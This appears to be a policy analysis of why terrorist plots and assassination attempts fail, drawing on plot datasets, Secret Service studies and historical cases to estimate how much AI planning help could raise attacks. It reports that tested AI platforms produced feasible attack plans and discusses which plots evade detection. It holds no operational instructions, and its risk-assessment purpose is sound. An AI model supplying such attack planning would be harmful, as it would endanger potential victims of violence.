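# Why violent attacks fail, and how much harm AI planning help could add

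## What an attack requires and what it means for one requirement to be binding

Planning is the part of a terrorist attack or an assassination that a person can do at a desk. It includes choosing a target, a method and a time, listing the supplies, and putting the steps in order. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this on request. Governments and AI companies therefore need to know how much more violence follows if a model writes a good attack plan.

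There is little doubt that models can write such plans. In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four of the most used AI platforms. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, each platform produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but the models put it together in hours, where GAO would have expected weeks or months. The test assessed the quality of the plans, but nobody had to carry one out, so it doesn't show how much they would help someone who meant to use them.

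Analysts disagree about how far better information or AI can overcome the incompetence that makes attacks fail. A 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, a defence news outlet, names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failed terrorist attacks, and concludes that better access to information can overcome them. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian also list inexperience and logistical incompetence among the reasons attacks collapse, along with stress and poor tradecraft. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, they conclude that AI cannot eliminate these constraints. They expect a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers.

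The word "incompetence" obscures the disagreement because it can mean either that a person does not know what to do, which a written answer may fix, or that the person knows and still cannot do it. The Breaking Defense article illustrates the stakes with two attacks from 2015. By its count, the San Bernardino shooting killed 14 people and the Islamic State attacks in Paris killed 130, and it warns of what would follow if attacks like the first became as complex as the second. The comparison shows how widely severity can vary, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of information, because a married couple carried out the first attack and an organised team, some of whose members had fought in Syria, carried out the second.

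### From idea to attack

An attack passes through roughly five stages. Someone forms the intent to commit violence, plans the attack, acquires what the plan calls for, approaches the target and acts. Other writers divide the sequence differently. Stratfor's *Defining the Terrorist Attack Cycle* (2012) has six stages (target selection, planning, deployment, attack, escape and exploitation), two of which come after the attack. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, has five: communication of intent, attempts to acquire capabilities, practice and training, the choice of target and method, and implementation. Outsiders can observe the first of these, but not an intention that a plotter keeps private.

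START adds that plots do not always follow the stages in order, since some plotters choose a target and a method before they try to acquire anything. The stages also vary greatly in length. A person who attacks with a kitchen knife may plan and equip himself within minutes, while a group that builds a weapon may spend years on acquisition alone. Longer stages tend to involve more precursor activity, which is preparation others can observe, such as meetings, purchases, travel or related crimes.

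A plotter needs four things to get from the first stage to the last. The first is planning knowledge, the information and judgement that a person can write down and give to someone else about which target, method and supplies to choose, when to act, and in what order. The second is execution skill, the practical ability to carry out a plan under real conditions. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and learn through practice or apprenticeship, as they learn to ride a bicycle. The third is nerve, the willingness to go through with violence when the moment comes. The fourth is avoiding detection until the plot is complete, whether by the police, intelligence services, guards, or acquaintances and companies that notice something odd.

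Chance is a fifth factor, and nobody controls it. A passer-by may happen to notice the attacker, or a politician may cancel a speech because of a cold. No adviser can supply luck, so even an excellent plan carried out skilfully can fail. Chance also makes single cases hard to interpret, because an attack that failed through bad luck can look badly planned afterwards.

The four requirements affect one another. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026*, the annual survey by the EU's police agency, describes two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives in September 2025 to attack a prominent public figure. They lacked planning knowledge, and they lost their secrecy when their internet searches for instructions led to their detection.

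### Four ways a plot can end

A plot is *foiled* when other people stop it. For example, a man tells a friend that he means to stab a town councillor, the friend calls the police, and officers arrest the man at home. A plot has *failed* when the plotter attempts the attack and it does not work, as when a man leaves a home-made bomb outside an office and it never goes off. A plot is *completed* when the plotter carries out the attack, whatever the toll. A man who slashes at shoppers in a market and wounds two of them has completed his attack even though everyone survives. A plot is *abandoned* when the plotter gives it up, as when a woman buys a knife, walks to a councillor's door, then turns round and throws the knife away.

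Published datasets classify plots differently. START codes a plot as failed if something internal to it went wrong, whether a mechanical mistake or a change of intention. The man with the dud bomb and the woman who went home would therefore fall into the same category, although better instructions might have made a difference in his case but not in hers. START also separates completed plots from successful ones, and it can give one plot several labels, since part of it may fail while the police foil the rest. Europol sorts attacks into completed, foiled and failed (22, 20 and 3 in the EU in 2025) and has no category for plots that the plotters abandoned. Abandoned plans that nobody else learned of will not appear in any dataset.

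A plot's outcome does not reliably show which requirement was missing, even though a foiled plot suggests detection and an abandoned one suggests lost nerve. For failed plots, the outcome is not even a rough guide, because poor knowledge, poor skill and bad luck can all produce the same dud. When police foil a plot with an early arrest, we know what stopped it first but not what would have stopped it next. For example, the man whom the police arrested at home might otherwise have lost his nerve at the councillor's door.

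### The recipe and the oven

A cook who has no oven gains nothing from a better bread recipe, because the lack of an oven is the binding constraint. Once the cook has an oven, a better recipe may help, or something else, such as stale flour, may be the new binding constraint.

The binding constraint on attacks is the requirement that, if eased, would most increase the number or severity of completed attacks. Suppose the police stop 80 of 100 plots, and of the 20 they miss, 10 fail because the plan was bad and 10 end in attacks. If every plotter had a perfect plan and nothing else changed, the police would still stop 80 plots, and attacks would rise from 10 to 20. If instead the police stopped nobody and plans stayed the same, there would be 50 attacks, assuming the 80 plots were of the same quality as the other 20. Avoiding detection is the binding constraint here, because removing that requirement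 multiplies attacks by five, while perfect planning only doubles them.

A doubling would still be grave, so a model that supplies planning knowledge could do serious harm even if that knowledge is not the binding requirement. The example also holds severity fixed. A better plan might raise the number of deaths in each attack without changing the number of attacks, which is what worries the Breaking Defense writer. Expected harm depends on how many people try, how many attacks result, and how many people die in each.

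The example also assumes that perfect planning leaves the other requirements unchanged, but the Belgian case showed that they are connected. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes two ways future AI could make bomb plots more dangerous. AI could raise the plotters' technical skill, and it could make them harder to detect, in part because someone with a capable model has less need to contact other people for support. If the report is right, a model that seems to supply only missing knowledge may also make plotters less likely to be detected.

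### Uplift, and what to compare it with

A model's contribution is usually called uplift, which is the added chance or scale of harm that a person achieves with an AI model, compared with the best help available without it. People who want to do harm already have search engines, manuals and, in some cases, human advisers, so a baseline of no knowledge would overstate uplift by including what they could have learned without the model.

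Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, set the baseline at open-source documents, search engines and commonly available software, and express uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

An uplift of 1 means that the model adds nothing. If people with a search engine score 20 out of 100 on a task and people with a model score 30, uplift is 1.5. If the comparison group had no tools and scored 5, the same model's uplift would be 6. When people without the model cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a flag for a novel capability, one that turns a harmless person into a viable threat, and they want it to get the closest scrutiny.

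They also recommend a third group in which the model does the task alone. Without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether the person and the model achieved something together or the person merely passed on the model's answer. The distinction matters for violent attacks because many more people can use a plan that requires no judgement from them.

AI companies have written the same baseline into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, which depends on "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and objects that the developer never states how much uplift is material. The threshold also leaves out help from other people, although GovAI's researchers point out that some plotters already receive mentoring from other terrorists over the internet. Such a mentor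 may be a remote planner, a member of an armed group who coaches an attacker in another country by online message. A model may add little for a plotter with a good mentor but could add a good deal for one who has only a search engine, so a single figure for a model's uplift will always be an average over people in very different positions.

The ratio also depends on what the experimenter chose to measure. If the task is to write a plan, U measures improvement in plans. Converting that into an effect on completed attacks requires an estimate of how often attacks fail because of poor planning.

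### Three kinds of AI help

A model can supply facts by answering a single question. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested 27 models with almost 2,500 single prompts. Around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Web search is a sensible baseline, so this is uplift, but only in separate pieces of planning knowledge.

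A model can also help over many exchanges, drafting a plan with the user and suggesting changes when the user reports what went wrong. CSIS describes this as help with iteration, and GovAI compares it to the troubleshooting and tailored guidance that online mentors provide. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, distinguishes two kinds of such help. "Generative uplift" is the gain when people create a plan from scratch with a model, compared with a group that has a search engine. "Revisionist uplift" is the gain when people use the model to improve a plan they have already written, which is closer to what an adviser does. Troubleshooting may also make up for some lack of execution skill, because a person who can describe a failure can get advice on it. But much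 tacit knowledge concerns things that a beginner does not notice and so cannot describe.

The third kind of help comes from an agent, an AI system that takes actions on the user's behalf. A separate GAO paper describes agentic AI as able to make and adjust plans autonomously, and gives the example of paired systems that write and deliver phishing emails. An agent can do work for the user as well as help with planning, and it could do some of the online parts of acquisition. In a physical attack, somebody still has to approach the target and act, and at that point the user's skill and nerve matter as much as before.

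How much AI planning help adds also depends on who receives it. Europol found that most attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods. A lone attacker with a common weapon needs little planning knowledge, so the outcome may well depend on whether they keep their nerve and avoid detection. An organised group depends on trust, money, coordination and experience, which CSIS does not expect AI to replace. A group seeking a chemical or biological weapon needs far more technical knowledge, so a model can contribute more, but the group also needs materials, a laboratory and tacit skill. For that reason, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the increase in real-world risk as substantially uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

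## How many plots fail, and how far the records can be trusted

Estimating how often poor planning stops an attack requires a count of plots and their outcomes. Several well-known terrorism databases can't be used for this because they leave out plots that never reached an attempt. The Global Terrorism Database, which START maintains, includes failed attacks but not plots that police foiled in advance. It therefore omits the 2006 plot to bring down several transatlantic airliners flying from Britain. Petter Nesser, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, argues in a lecture on the University of Oslo website that this plot could have killed more people than jihadists had killed in Europe since the 1990s. Researchers who wanted to include foiled plots have had to compile their own data from news reports, court records and official statements.

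### The main collections

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010, excluding those in Iraq and Afghanistan. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders foiled 128 of them, 15 failed in the attempt, and the plotters called off nine. For the remaining 24, public sources gave no clear reason or contradicted one another. Because the collection includes only unsuccessful plots, it cannot show what share of all plots fail, or whether informants and tips from the public, which are common in foiled plots, were just as common in plots that ended in killing. Dahl acknowledges this limitation.

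The 2017 START brief by Dahl, Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson also includes successful plots. It covers 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. Fifteen succeeded completely, 83 were foiled by other people, six failed without being foiled, and 17 had mixed outcomes. Counting the mixed outcomes, other people foiled 82% of the plots at least partly, and 16 plots involved some failure by the plotters. The same project collected 314 plots in allied countries, but the brief doesn't break those down by outcome.

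Jordan (2012), in *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010*, sorts 85 incidents by outcome. The authorities disrupted 63, another 19 failed, and only three achieved what the attackers intended: the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the murder of the film director Theo van Gogh later that year, and the London bombings of July 2005.

*American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) compares 39 jihadist homicides in the United States between 1990 and 2014 with 232 unsuccessful plots. Police stopped more than 92% of the unsuccessful plots. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) uses the broadest collection, which covers extremists of every ideology who radicalised in the United States. Excluding financial crimes, it contains 1,201 premeditated property crimes and violent plots from 1990 to 2021. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue,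 which researches extremism, published the most recent count. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in a single year.

There is less research on the American far right alone. *What Went Wrong* (*Crime & Delinquency*, November 2025) compares unsuccessful far-right plots with completed ones and starts from the premise that terrorist plots fail more often than they succeed. Most of the collections support that premise, but by very different margins.

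| Collection | What it counts | Cases | Foiled | Failed | Completed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | Plots against US targets that the plotters did not carry out, or that killed no intended victim and did no major damage | 176 | 73% | 9% | Excluded | 5% called off, 14% unknown |
| START | Jihadist plots to use violence in the US | 121 | 69% | 5% | 12% | 14% mixed |
| Gruenewald and colleagues | Jihadist killings, and plots in which an indicted person took an overt step; each target counts separately | 271 | 79% | 7% | 14% | – |
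| Jordan | Jihadist attacks in Western Europe, and conspiracies reported in the media, nearly all with arrests | 85 | 74% | 22% | 4% | – |
| Jensen and colleagues | Premeditated extremist violence or property crime in the US, with at least one practical step | 1,201 | about 50% | about 8% | 43% | – |
| ISD | Attacks and disrupted plots in the US in 2025 with links to extremism, online radicalisation or grievance | 74 | 47% | No category | 53% | – |

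### Why the shares differ

Much of the variation comes from how success is defined. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) observes that success is often hard to tell from failure. Jensen and colleagues measure it in two ways. Plotters used a weapon, whatever the result, in 43% of their cases, and achieved their immediate goal in about 30%. The gap is wider for plots meant to kill or injure at least four people, of which 28% ended with the use of a weapon and 9% caused four or more casualties.

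Sources also classify individual cases differently for the same reason. On Christmas Day 2009 a man set off a device on an airliner and killed nobody. The US National Counterterrorism Center recorded this as an attack, while Dahl recorded it as a failure. In 2010 a woman stabbed a British member of parliament, who survived. Jordan classes the stabbing as a failed attack because she meant to kill him. Under the definition in the previous section, it would be a completed attack because she carried it out.

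These schemes also classify abandoned plots inconsistently. Saajid Badat was supposed to blow up an airliner at about the same time as Richard Reid, the "shoe bomber" of December 2001, but backed out. British police arrested him two years later with the explosives still at his home. He appears in Dahl's dataset as a plotter who called off his attack and in Jordan's as one whom the authorities disrupted. Dahl's classification is better, because Badat had already backed out when police arrested him.

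The totals also depend on what is counted as one incident. Gruenewald and colleagues count each target separately, so the two men who shot people around Washington in 2002 account for 15 of the 39 homicides, and one foiled plotter with a list of more than 20 targets adds more than 20 unsuccessful plots. In Jordan's data, one Italian, Domenico Quaranta, carried out four of the nine failed attacks by people acting alone.

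Researchers also define "plot" differently. The Heritage Foundation's *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* counts 39 in roughly the decade after the 2001 attacks. Dahl counts 121 over a slightly shorter period, partly because that count includes plots overseas and plots that fell apart without outside intervention.

Finally, the collections contain different mixtures of crime. Jensen and colleagues found that plotters used their weapon in 77% of property crimes, 52% of plots aimed at a few people and 28% of plots aimed at many. In their data, the share of all plots that achieved their goal fell from 48% in the 1990s to 25% in the decade to 2021. They attribute the fall partly to the growth of policing after 2001 and partly to a shift towards mass-casualty plots, which usually fail. The average success rate can therefore change even when no type of plot has become harder to carry out.

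### Plots that leave no record

Plots that people abandon in private are missing from all of these collections. Dahl found only nine plots that the plotters had called off, and notes that such cases may seem rare only because people rarely learn of them. Badat's change of heart became public because the police arrested him. Gruenewald and colleagues require an indictment for inclusion, and Jensen and colleagues require an arrest, a charge or a conviction, so both datasets leave out plotters who stop early enough to avoid the police.

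The number of plots missing from the records depends on what counts as a plot. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, whom Dahl quotes, says that terrorists who talk about operations are partly thinking about opportunities and partly fantasising. Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, claimed a part in at least 30 plots. If every such idea counts, almost all plots are abandoned and the figure means little. A stricter definition could require some practical step, but an unknown number of people take one and go no further. This is less of a problem for attempts to assassinate national leaders, because a shot at a president seldom goes unreported.

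Some missing plots skew the figures in the opposite direction, making detection look less important than it was. Intelligence services keep part of their work secret, and Dahl has no doubt that they have foiled plots the public knows nothing about.

### Undercover operations

Many foiled plots in the United States involved a government informant or an undercover officer. Gruenewald and colleagues found informants in over 64% of the unsuccessful jihadist plots and undercover agents in 42%. The FBI regards foiled plots as victories, while civil rights groups ask whether its agents largely manufactured some of them.

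Figures from START show how an undercover operation can advance a plot. Of the 42 American plots that reached the final stage, the authorities had known of 12 since the plotters first voiced their intent. In most of those 12, undercover officers supplied weapons that did not work and waited for the plotters to collect them or try to set them off. Without the operation, some of these plotters might have found a real weapon, and others might never have got beyond talk.

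Cases differ in how much the suspects depended on an informant. In 2006 a shop assistant in New Jersey alerted the police to a video of men firing what looked like automatic rifles. The FBI then placed two informants among the men and watched them for 15 months before arresting them over a plan to attack the Fort Dix army base. Dahl's detailed account shows that the men were training together before any informant arrived. The case of Nicholas Teausant, a 20-year-old student in California, is more doubtful. According to Gruenewald and colleagues, an FBI informant befriended him online after he posted about joining a holy war. He called off a plan against the Los Angeles subway when he heard of another man's arrest, and officers later caught him on his way to Syria. He said he would not have tried to travel without the informant's encouragement.

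To settle the matter, Gruenewald and colleagues asked whether thwarted plotters resemble killers. If they do, the police are stopping people who would otherwise have killed. But two thirds of the unsuccessful plots involved bombs, compared with 8% of the deadly attacks, excluding the Washington shootings. Thwarted plotters were also more likely to have been arrested before (38% against 20%). The researchers conclude that there is reason to doubt the two groups are the same kind of people.

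However, the difference in weapons is hard to interpret. A bomb takes longer to prepare than a shooting, which gives the police more time to discover the plot, and undercover officers sometimes provide a fake bomb. Both would raise the share of bombers in the unsuccessful group even if the plotters had started out just like the killers. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that every thwarted plotter would have gone on to kill, but it does not show how many would have.

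### Official counts

Governments benefit from long lists of foiled plots because such lists make the threat look real and the spending worthwhile. In October 2005 the White House published a list of ten serious al-Qaeda plots that it said the United States and its partners had disrupted. When Dahl wrote five years later, the public still knew little about several of them, including one against an unnamed tourist site outside the United States.

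Critics have used prosecution data to argue that such claims are inflated. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse at Syracuse University examined cases against people the government had identified as international terrorists in the five years after September 2001. Dahl reports that only about one in five ended in a conviction and that most of those convicted received no prison time. A 2006 study from New York University found that the vast majority of cases the government first announced as terrorism had no link to terrorism by the time they reached court.

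This evidence is a stronger reason to doubt official totals than to doubt the academic collections. Many terrorism prosecutions concern money or false documents and involve no plot, while a real plot can end without a conviction because the evidence is secret. But the academic collections can also include doubtful cases. Dahl uses the "Lackawanna Six", a group of men from near Buffalo who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, as a case study of a foiled plot, while reporting that they were not planning any attack when the FBI arrested them.

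Some researchers grade their evidence to limit the effect of unreliable records. Nesser thinks institutional checks keep official manipulation fairly small in democracies, but he warns in the University of Oslo lecture that a case can look quite different at trial from how it looked in the first news reports. He drops plots if the evidence on the perpetrator, the target and the preparations is all uncertain. Jordan puts 56 incidents in a stronger category, for attempted attacks and conspiracies that led to a conviction, and 29 in a weaker one. By those definitions, the 29 weaker cases should all be disrupted plots. If so, excluding them lowers the disrupted share from 74% to 61% and raises the failed share from 22% to 34%. Including doubtful cases therefore makes the police look more successful, because nearly all of them count as disrupted plots.

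### Short plots and long ones

The longer a plot lasts, the more time the police have to foil it. Gruenewald and colleagues cite Edward Kaplan's estimate that jihadist plots in the United States last about nine months on average before an arrest or an attack. If, for illustration, a plot has a 10% chance of being discovered each month, a nine-month plot has a 39% chance of escaping notice (0.9⁹), while a one-week plot has a chance of about 98%. Most simple attacks could therefore succeed in escaping notice because they take less time to plan, even if the police are just as good at noticing them.

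The data fit this account. A study from Nesser's institute found that jihadists acting alone in Europe went undetected in 57% of cases, compared with 26% for groups. *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes of Far-Right Terrorism Incidents* (Klein, Gruenewald and Smith, 2016) linked success in American far-right incidents to people acting alone, conventional weapons and relatively little precursor activity. But attackers who escape detection can still fail. In Jordan's data, none of the 15 incidents that involved someone acting alone ended as the attacker intended. The police stopped six, and the other nine failed. Jordan blames a lack of professionalism and expert support.

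Counting only completed attacks would miss 58% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe, according to *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), and would hide the networks that keep planning large attacks and getting caught. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether they count plots or attacks, even after adjusting for the strength of a country's security services. Plot data are the better record, but they overrepresent the long, elaborate plots that the police have time to find.

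### How recorded plots exaggerate detection

Suppose 100 people each take a first practical step towards an attack. Fifty give up, and only two of those 50 are ever noticed. The police foil 30. Ten try and fail, and eight of those attempts leave some public trace. The last ten complete an attack.

A researcher working from public records would find 50 plots (2 + 30 + 8 + 10). The police foiled 30 of those, or 60%, but only 30% of all the plots that people began. Abandonment ended half of all the plots but accounts for 4% of the recorded ones. If undercover officers also drew in 20 people who would never have started a plot alone, and arrested them all, the researcher would find 70 plots, 71% of them foiled, although the officers had prevented no additional attack. Secrecy about foiled plots lowers their recorded share, but not necessarily enough to cancel the error. If, without those 20 extra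 cases, ten of the 30 foiled plots had stayed secret, the foiled share would be 20 out of 40, or 50%, still well above the true 30%.

### From totals to the binding constraint

The totals support a limited conclusion. Among the jihadist plots that became public in the United States and Western Europe, outside intervention ended far more than the plotters' own mistakes did, and very few ambitious plots killed as many people as the plotters wanted. This conclusion does not apply to simple attacks or to people who gave up in private.

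The totals are much less useful for estimating how far better planning could raise the number of attacks. A crude upper estimate assumes that every failed attempt failed for lack of planning knowledge and would have succeeded with a perfect plan. Completed attacks would then rise by about a fifth in the data from Jensen and colleagues. In START's data, complete successes would rise from 15 to 21, or by 40%. In Jordan's data, they would rise from three to 22, more than sevenfold. Most of that spread comes from Jordan's strict definition of success and the small number of attacks that met it.

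Even a perfect record of how many plots were foiled, failed, completed or abandoned would not show whether planning knowledge or detection matters more, because it would not show what the foiled plotters would have done if the police had not stopped them. In the imaginary 100 plots, perfect planning would at most turn the ten failed attempts into attacks, making 20 in all. The effect of removing detection depends on the 30 people the police stopped. If they were like the other 70, most would have given up, and attacks would rise only from ten to about 14. Planning knowledge would then matter more than detection. If they were as determined as the 20 who made an attempt, half of them would have succeeded, attacks would rise to 25, and detection would matter more.

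## What stopped assassins, and what did not

One way to learn what foiled attackers would have done is to ask them, as the US Secret Service, which protects the president, did in the 1990s. According to NPR's *Fame Through Assassination*, the idea came from the mid-1980s, when over 18 months the agency learned of four separate threats to the lives of President Ronald Reagan and Vice President George H. W. Bush. In two cases, would-be assassins appeared at public events with weapons, and in the other two, the authorities intercepted them beforehand. None of the four cases made the news. The agency's leaders decided they needed to know more about how such people behave, and the psychologist Robert Fein and the Secret Service agent Bryan Vossekuil set out to study as many of them as they could find.

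### The Secret Service study

For their Exceptional Case Study Project, Fein and Vossekuil studied all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or approached one to attack, between 1949 and 1996. They published the results in *Assassination in the United States* (1999) and then wrote a guide for the police, *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (2000). The 83 people took part in 74 incidents. Sixteen belonged to groups and 67 acted alone. Forty-three attacked, and the other 40 were "near-lethal approachers", who approached a target to attack but got no further. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, would fit that description.

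The researchers collected every document they could find on each person and interviewed more than 20 of them, many in prison. They told the prisoners that they were trying to prevent such attacks and that each prisoner was one of the few experts. Most were glad to talk. Such interviews can reveal how someone moved from an idea to an attack, which court records often leave out. But the interviews also depend on the memory and honesty of people who may want to look more rational, or less responsible, than they were.

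Almost none of the attacks were impulsive. Fein and Vossekuil found that the idea usually grew over weeks, months or even years. Most of the 83 prepared in several ways, such as finding out where the target would be, getting a weapon or looking at the security, and some rehearsed. Most had used weapons before, but few had formal weapons training or had been arrested for a violent crime. Almost half had been to college. Fairly ordinary people could evidently learn enough to get near a prominent person decades before chatbots existed. But Fein and Vossekuil did not grade the plans, so their findings cannot show whether better plans would have led to more deaths.

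The researchers judged that only one person who acted alone, Sirhan Sirhan, might have had a mainly political motive, as quoted by the political science site Good Authority. He murdered Senator Robert F. Kennedy in 1968, and even he may have wanted fame more. Other attackers wanted revenge, an end to their own pain, money, or a special relationship with the target. Attention or notoriety was a goal in 38% of the incidents. These findings surprised people who thought of assassins as either political fanatics or madmen.

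An attacker who wants fame can choose among many targets. Randy Borum, a psychologist who worked on the study, told NPR that about half of the 83 considered more than one. One man was targeting his state's governor until he heard that the vice president was coming to the area. He knew from his reading that nobody had tried to kill a sitting vice president, and he thought historians might give him a whole chapter. Others changed targets because they thought they couldn't get near the original one. Good protection may therefore lead an attacker to target someone else.

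Researchers disagree about the role of mental illness in assassination. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that it rarely plays a key part. But Meloy (2011), in *Approaching and Attacking Public Figures*, points out that 43% of their subjects had a history of delusions and that mental health professionals had evaluated 61% at some point. Dietz and Martell (2010), in *Approaching and Stalking Public Figures*, hold that every lone stranger who attacked an American public figure was mentally disordered, at least in the cases where enough is publicly known to tell. Part of the disagreement arises because Fein and Vossekuil ask whether illness caused the attack, while Dietz and Martell ask whether the attacker was ill.

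Mental illness often does not prevent people from planning an attack. Most of the mentally ill people in the Secret Service study stayed organised enough to plan and mount one. However, Meloy reports that 25% of attackers were delusional at the time of the incident, compared with 60% of near-lethal approachers, who only came close to attacking. Delusions may have made people worse at carrying out their plans or more conspicuous to guards and police, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

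About two thirds of the subjects had also spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack, usually to family, friends or colleagues, though some only wrote in a diary. Telling other people is known as leakage, and tips from acquaintances expose many terrorist plots too. Fewer than a tenth of the 83 subjects made a direct threat to the target or the police, and none of the 43 attackers did. Leakage gave others a chance to intervene, but in those 43 cases either nobody passed the information on or nobody acted on it in time.

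People sometimes acted in time. In *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*, Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues count more than two dozen planned attacks on public officials since 1949 that ended before the attacker came within lethal range. But an attacker who turns back may just be waiting for a better chance. Dietz and Martell know of several people who stalked public figures while armed, held back because the circumstances looked unfavourable, and later injured someone. They suspect that many similar episodes went unnoticed.

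### Attacks that got through

*Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015* (Meloy and Amman, 2016) picks up roughly where the Secret Service stopped. J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, and Molly Amman, then at the FBI, searched news reports for attacks on public figures, found 62 and kept 56, involving 58 attackers. They included only attackers who got close to the target or a stand-in, delivered a weapon remotely, or entered a private place where they believed the target to be, and who showed both the intent and the immediate capacity to do potentially lethal harm. They left out intimate partner violence and large terrorist attacks. They also left out anyone police or guards stopped earlier, because they wanted to study failures of protection.

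| | Secret Service study, 1949–1996 | Meloy and Amman's study, 1995–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| People included | 83 who attacked or came close | 58 who got through |
| Targets in politics, government or the courts | 68% | 38% |
| Wanted fame or notoriety | 38% of incidents | One attacker, or 2% of those whose motive was known |
| Delusional at the time | 43% | 36%, where known |
| Made a direct threat beforehand | 7% | 5%, where known |
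| Violent past | 20% had an arrest for a violent crime | 77% had a history of criminal violence, where known |

The two studies agree that attackers seldom threaten their targets first. They differ most on fame. Meloy and Amman suggest that the internet has made it easier to become famous without killing anyone, but differences in the studies' methods and targets seem at least as likely an explanation. Meloy and Amman interviewed none of the attackers, and a wish for notoriety may come out only in an interview. Eleven of their targets were athletes, several of whom were victims of robberies or nightclub quarrels, and in 39% of all incidents the victim already knew the attacker. Many of these attackers were settling a grievance or committing another crime, which is consistent with their records of violence.

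The attackers were also dangerous once they got through. Somebody died in 31 of the 56 incidents (55%), though not always the intended target. Meloy and Amman suggest long surveillance or planning may have been unnecessary in many cases. Most attackers survived unharmed, and nearly three quarters of those who could flee did so. Meloy and Amman therefore think visible security deters some people, because an attacker who hopes to escape has more to fear from guards than one who expects to die.

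### Why the outcome of an attempt is close to random

National leaders are much harder to kill. In *Hit or Miss?*, the economists Jones and Olken found reports of 298 assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59, or 20%, killed the leader. Among attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, the success rate was just under a quarter. Neither rate is directly comparable with Meloy and Amman's 55%, which counts the death of anyone present and includes many victims who had no bodyguards. Still, the gap suggests that protection helps considerably even after an attack has begun.

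The economists Jones and Olken wanted to know whether killing a leader changes a country's politics; they were not studying attackers. They compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Comparing countries with and without assassinations would have been misleading, because people are more likely to try to kill leaders in countries already in turmoil. Comparing successful and failed attempts is fair if, once an attempt is under way, its outcome is unrelated to where the country was already heading.

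They argue that this is roughly true because the outcome depends so much on small accidents, such as a bullet passing an inch to one side or a speaker leaving a hall a few minutes early. They also found that countries and leaders looked broadly similar before successful and failed attempts. On that basis, they concluded that assassinating autocrats produces sustained moves towards democracy.

When Jones and Olken treat the outcome of an attempt as random, they need it to be unrelated only to the country's political future. It can still depend on the attacker's knowledge and skill. Suppose that half of all attackers are competent and kill the leader 30% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The overall rate is 20%, as in their data. If competent attackers are equally common in stable and unstable countries, the comparison still works, even though competence triples the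 chance of success. Their result does show that large political differences between countries do little to predict who survives an attempt, which makes it plausible that much of the remaining variation is luck.

The 20% success rate also limits how many more deaths better attackers could cause at this stage. If every recorded attempt had succeeded, five times as many leaders would have died. Planning alone could not achieve that, because no plan can remove luck. The number of people who try matters just as much. At a 20% success rate, 100 attempts kill 20 leaders. Adding 50 attempts with the same success rate would kill another ten, as would raising the success rate of the original 100 to 30%. Help that encouraged more people to try could therefore do as much harm as help that improved their plans.

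### Eight attempts

Individual cases show how the requirements combine, and where luck enters. Official inquiries, trials and historical research have documented the following eight unusually well.

On 28 June 1914 six armed conspirators waited along the route of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's motorcade in Sarajevo. Some of them had practised shooting, and the newspapers had announced the visit. Four did nothing as the car went past, and one of them, Vaso Čubrilović, said at the trial that he had felt sorry for the archduke's wife. Another conspirator threw a bomb, which exploded under the car behind. Most of the group had lacked nerve and one had lacked skill, and the plot seemed to be over. Then Franz Ferdinand decided to visit a wounded officer in hospital, and nobody told his driver that the route had changed. The driver took the old turning and stopped to go back, which gave the group another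 chance. Gavrilo Princip was standing close by and shot the archduke and his wife dead.

Early in the Second World War, Georg Elser, a German carpenter, came closer than almost anyone to killing Adolf Hitler. The record of his interrogation by the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, describes about a year of preparation, including many nights of undetected work in the Munich beer hall where Hitler spoke every November. His bomb went off at the time he had set on 8 November 1939 and killed eight people, but Hitler had left 13 minutes earlier. Fog had made flying uncertain, so Hitler had cut the evening short to catch a train. Elser had planning knowledge, skill, nerve and secrecy, but his attempt failed because of the weather. Border guards had already arrested him near Switzerland for reasons unrelated to the bomb.

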